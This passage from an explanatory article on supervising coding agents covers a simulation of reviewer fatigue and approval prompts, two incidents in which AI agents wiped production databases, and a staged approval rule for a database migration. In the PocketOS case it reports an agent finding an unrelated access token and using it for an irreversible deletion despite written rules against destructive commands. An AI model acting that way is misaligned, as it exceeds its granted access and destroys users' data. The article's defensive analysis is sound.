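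Suppose an agent proposes 60 actions and only the last is dangerous. If the reviewer sees all 60, there is a 30 per cent chance of catching it. If a guard lets 40 harmless actions run without review and sends the reviewer the other 20, including the dangerous one, the reviewer will certainly catch it. Even a poor guard can therefore improve safety, provided it sends the dangerous action to the reviewer more than 30 per cent of the time.

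Turan ran the simulation on 125 actions, such as installing a package or deploying to a test server, and tried three values of *C*.

| *C* | Safest share of actions to review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the person reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

When fatigue is included, having the person review everything lets through 13 to 17 percentage points more of the dangerous actions than the best setting. Without fatigue, the policy with the lowest penalty for the same guard was to send almost everything to the person, because the guard was bad at recognising danger and Turan penalised the worst mistakes 50 times as heavily as a false alarm.

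Turan did not test the model on people. The formula is an assumption, and Turan acknowledges that the result follows from it. To check whether reviewers agree about what is risky, the study used three AI personas instead of people, and they agreed only moderately.

The percentages are a poor guide to how often a real agent should ask for approval. Turan labelled 83 of the 125 actions as dangerous, whereas OpenAI's reviewer refused only 7 of 720. The simulated reviewer also never recovers, although in research on vigilance a half-hour break reduced or removed the decline.

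Anthropic's experiment supports the assumption that people catch less as prompts accumulate, but it suggests that they start from a much lower rate than Turan assumes. Turan's reviewer begins by catching 100 per cent and never falls below 20 per cent, while Anthropic's testers began at about 17 per cent. If that is typical, most dangerous commands get past people who aren't yet tired, so cutting the number of prompts won't be enough. The prompts also have to be worth reading, as plans seem to be.

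### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental firms. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, which developers use for testing. PocketOS's founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

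When the agent ran into a problem with its login details, it looked for an access token (a kind of password for programs) and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that it also allowed deletions. The agent used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging.

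| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Start | The agent sends one deletion request, which Railway's system carries out without asking for confirmation |
| 9 seconds | The database is gone, and its backups appear to be gone too |
| Within 10 minutes | Crane contacts Railway's chief executive |
| Saturday morning | Customers arrive to collect cars, and the rental firms have no record of who they are |
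| More than 30 hours | Railway still can't say whether it can recover the data; PocketOS is running on a three-month-old backup |
| 27 April | Crane reports that Railway has recovered the data |

Someone watching the screen would have had almost no chance to intervene. In the British simulator study, drivers took three to five seconds on average to take control after an alarm, and here there was no alarm. The developer would have had to spot the deletion in a line of code, realise that the volume was live, and stop the agent. Stopping it after it had sent the request would probably have changed nothing, because the deletion took only one request.

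An approval prompt would have given her unlimited time. Crane describes written rules that told the agent not to run destructive commands, but mentions no prompt for this one. Even a prompt might not have been enough, because the command identified the volume only by a string of letters and numbers and didn't show that it held live data.

Railway could have made the deletion reversible, as it already did for customers who deleted a volume through its website. Abdelwahab explains in Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that these customers had 48 hours to undo a deletion, but a program that sent the same request got no such delay. Railway has since extended the 48 hours to programs. Crane raised the alarm within 10 minutes, so the delay would have left him more than 47 hours to undo the deletion.

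Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane writes that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but the website didn't make clear which one to choose. He also says the deletion made the backups look unavailable. The recovery was apparently complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). But it came about three days after the deletion, and by then Crane had spent a day helping rental firms rebuild their bookings from payment records and emails.

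### A worked rule for a database migration

Three months after the PocketOS deletion, another agent wiped a live database while working on a migration, which is a change to a database's structure. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), the developer had given Claude Opus 5 access to the production database of a personal project. The agent ran a command that compares versions of a database's structure. The command uses a second, disposable database for its calculations, and the agent gave the live database's address as the disposable one.

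Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that the command emptied all 22 tables within ten minutes. Backups saved only part of the data, though the developer could recover or rebuild most of the content. Madden (2026) explains in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that the tool, Prisma, wiped the disposable database at the start of every run without a prompt. A rule that required approval only for commands with "delete" or "drop" in their names would have missed this command.

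The following rule is an illustration, with invented figures. An online shop stores the addresses of 200,000 customers in a single column of its database. It wants separate columns for street, town and postcode, and will eventually delete the old column. The rule gives the developer one of three roles at each step:

- **Away:** she may do anything, including sleep.
- **Reachable:** she may do other work or read a magazine, but must answer an alert within 30 minutes.
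- **Watching:** she follows the step on screen and does nothing else.

| Step | Developer's role | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write the migration and test it on invented data | Away | Stop after two hours and leave a report |
| 2. Rehearse it on an isolated copy of the live database | Away | Delete the copy and report the failure |
| 3. Back up the live database and check that the backup can be restored | Reachable | Without a working backup, go no further |
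| 4. Add the three empty columns to the live database | Reachable | Cancel if the change holds up orders for more than five seconds |
| 5. Copy the addresses across, 5,000 at a time | Reachable | Pause if a check fails; the shop keeps using the old column |
| 6. Switch the shop to the new columns | Watching for 15 minutes | Switch back if errors rise or she hasn't confirmed that the shop works |
| 7. Two weeks later, make a fresh backup and delete the old column | Watching, with a second person's approval | Keep the column unless both approve; restore it from the backup if something breaks |

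The roles depend on how easily the shop can undo each step. In the first two steps, the agent can damage only test data and copies. Step 5 copies the addresses in 40 batches. A mistake there affects at most 5,000 new entries before a check catches it, and the original addresses remain in the old column. From step 4 until step 7, the shop saves every new or changed address in both places, so it can switch back without losing any. Only step 7 destroys live data, and the agent can wait indefinitely for approval because keeping an unused column does little harm.

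The developer needs to be reachable in steps 3 to 5 because a fallback can leave the work half done. If she takes an hour to answer, the migration finishes an hour later. The watching period in step 6 is short because most of the decline in vigilance happens in the first 15 minutes. If the shop wants an hour of watching, several people should take turns.

The agent asks for approval only three times, before steps 3, 6 and 7. Each prompt shows the database's name, how many records will change and how to undo the change. The developer is more likely to read three such prompts than a hundred requests to run individual commands.

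The shop should enforce the rule by limiting the agent's access, not just by giving it instructions. During steps 1 and 2, the agent's computer holds no password or token for the live database. That precaution alone would have prevented both the PocketOS and July deletions. For the later steps, a separate program holds the password and runs only the migration the developer has approved.

Madden writes that his employer, Prisma, is planning a service of this kind. It would test a migration on a copy of the production database and make a backup just before the real run. The newest version of Prisma also labels each operation as additive, widening, data or destructive, so a company's software could require someone to watch any operation labelled "destructive". A label wouldn't show that the agent had copied towns into the postcode column, so the shop still needs the rehearsal and the checks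 after each batch.

Claude Code's auto mode blocks production migrations by default, and a developer can add a rule that forces a prompt before particular commands. Both are useful as additional protection, but the only copy of a customer's data shouldn't depend solely on a reviewer that misses one dangerous command in ten.

Following the whole rule might take an hour of the developer's attention over two weeks. That is too much for a hobby project, where losing the data may mean losing only a weekend's work. But even a hobbyist can keep the live password off the agent's computer and store a backup somewhere the agent can't reach.
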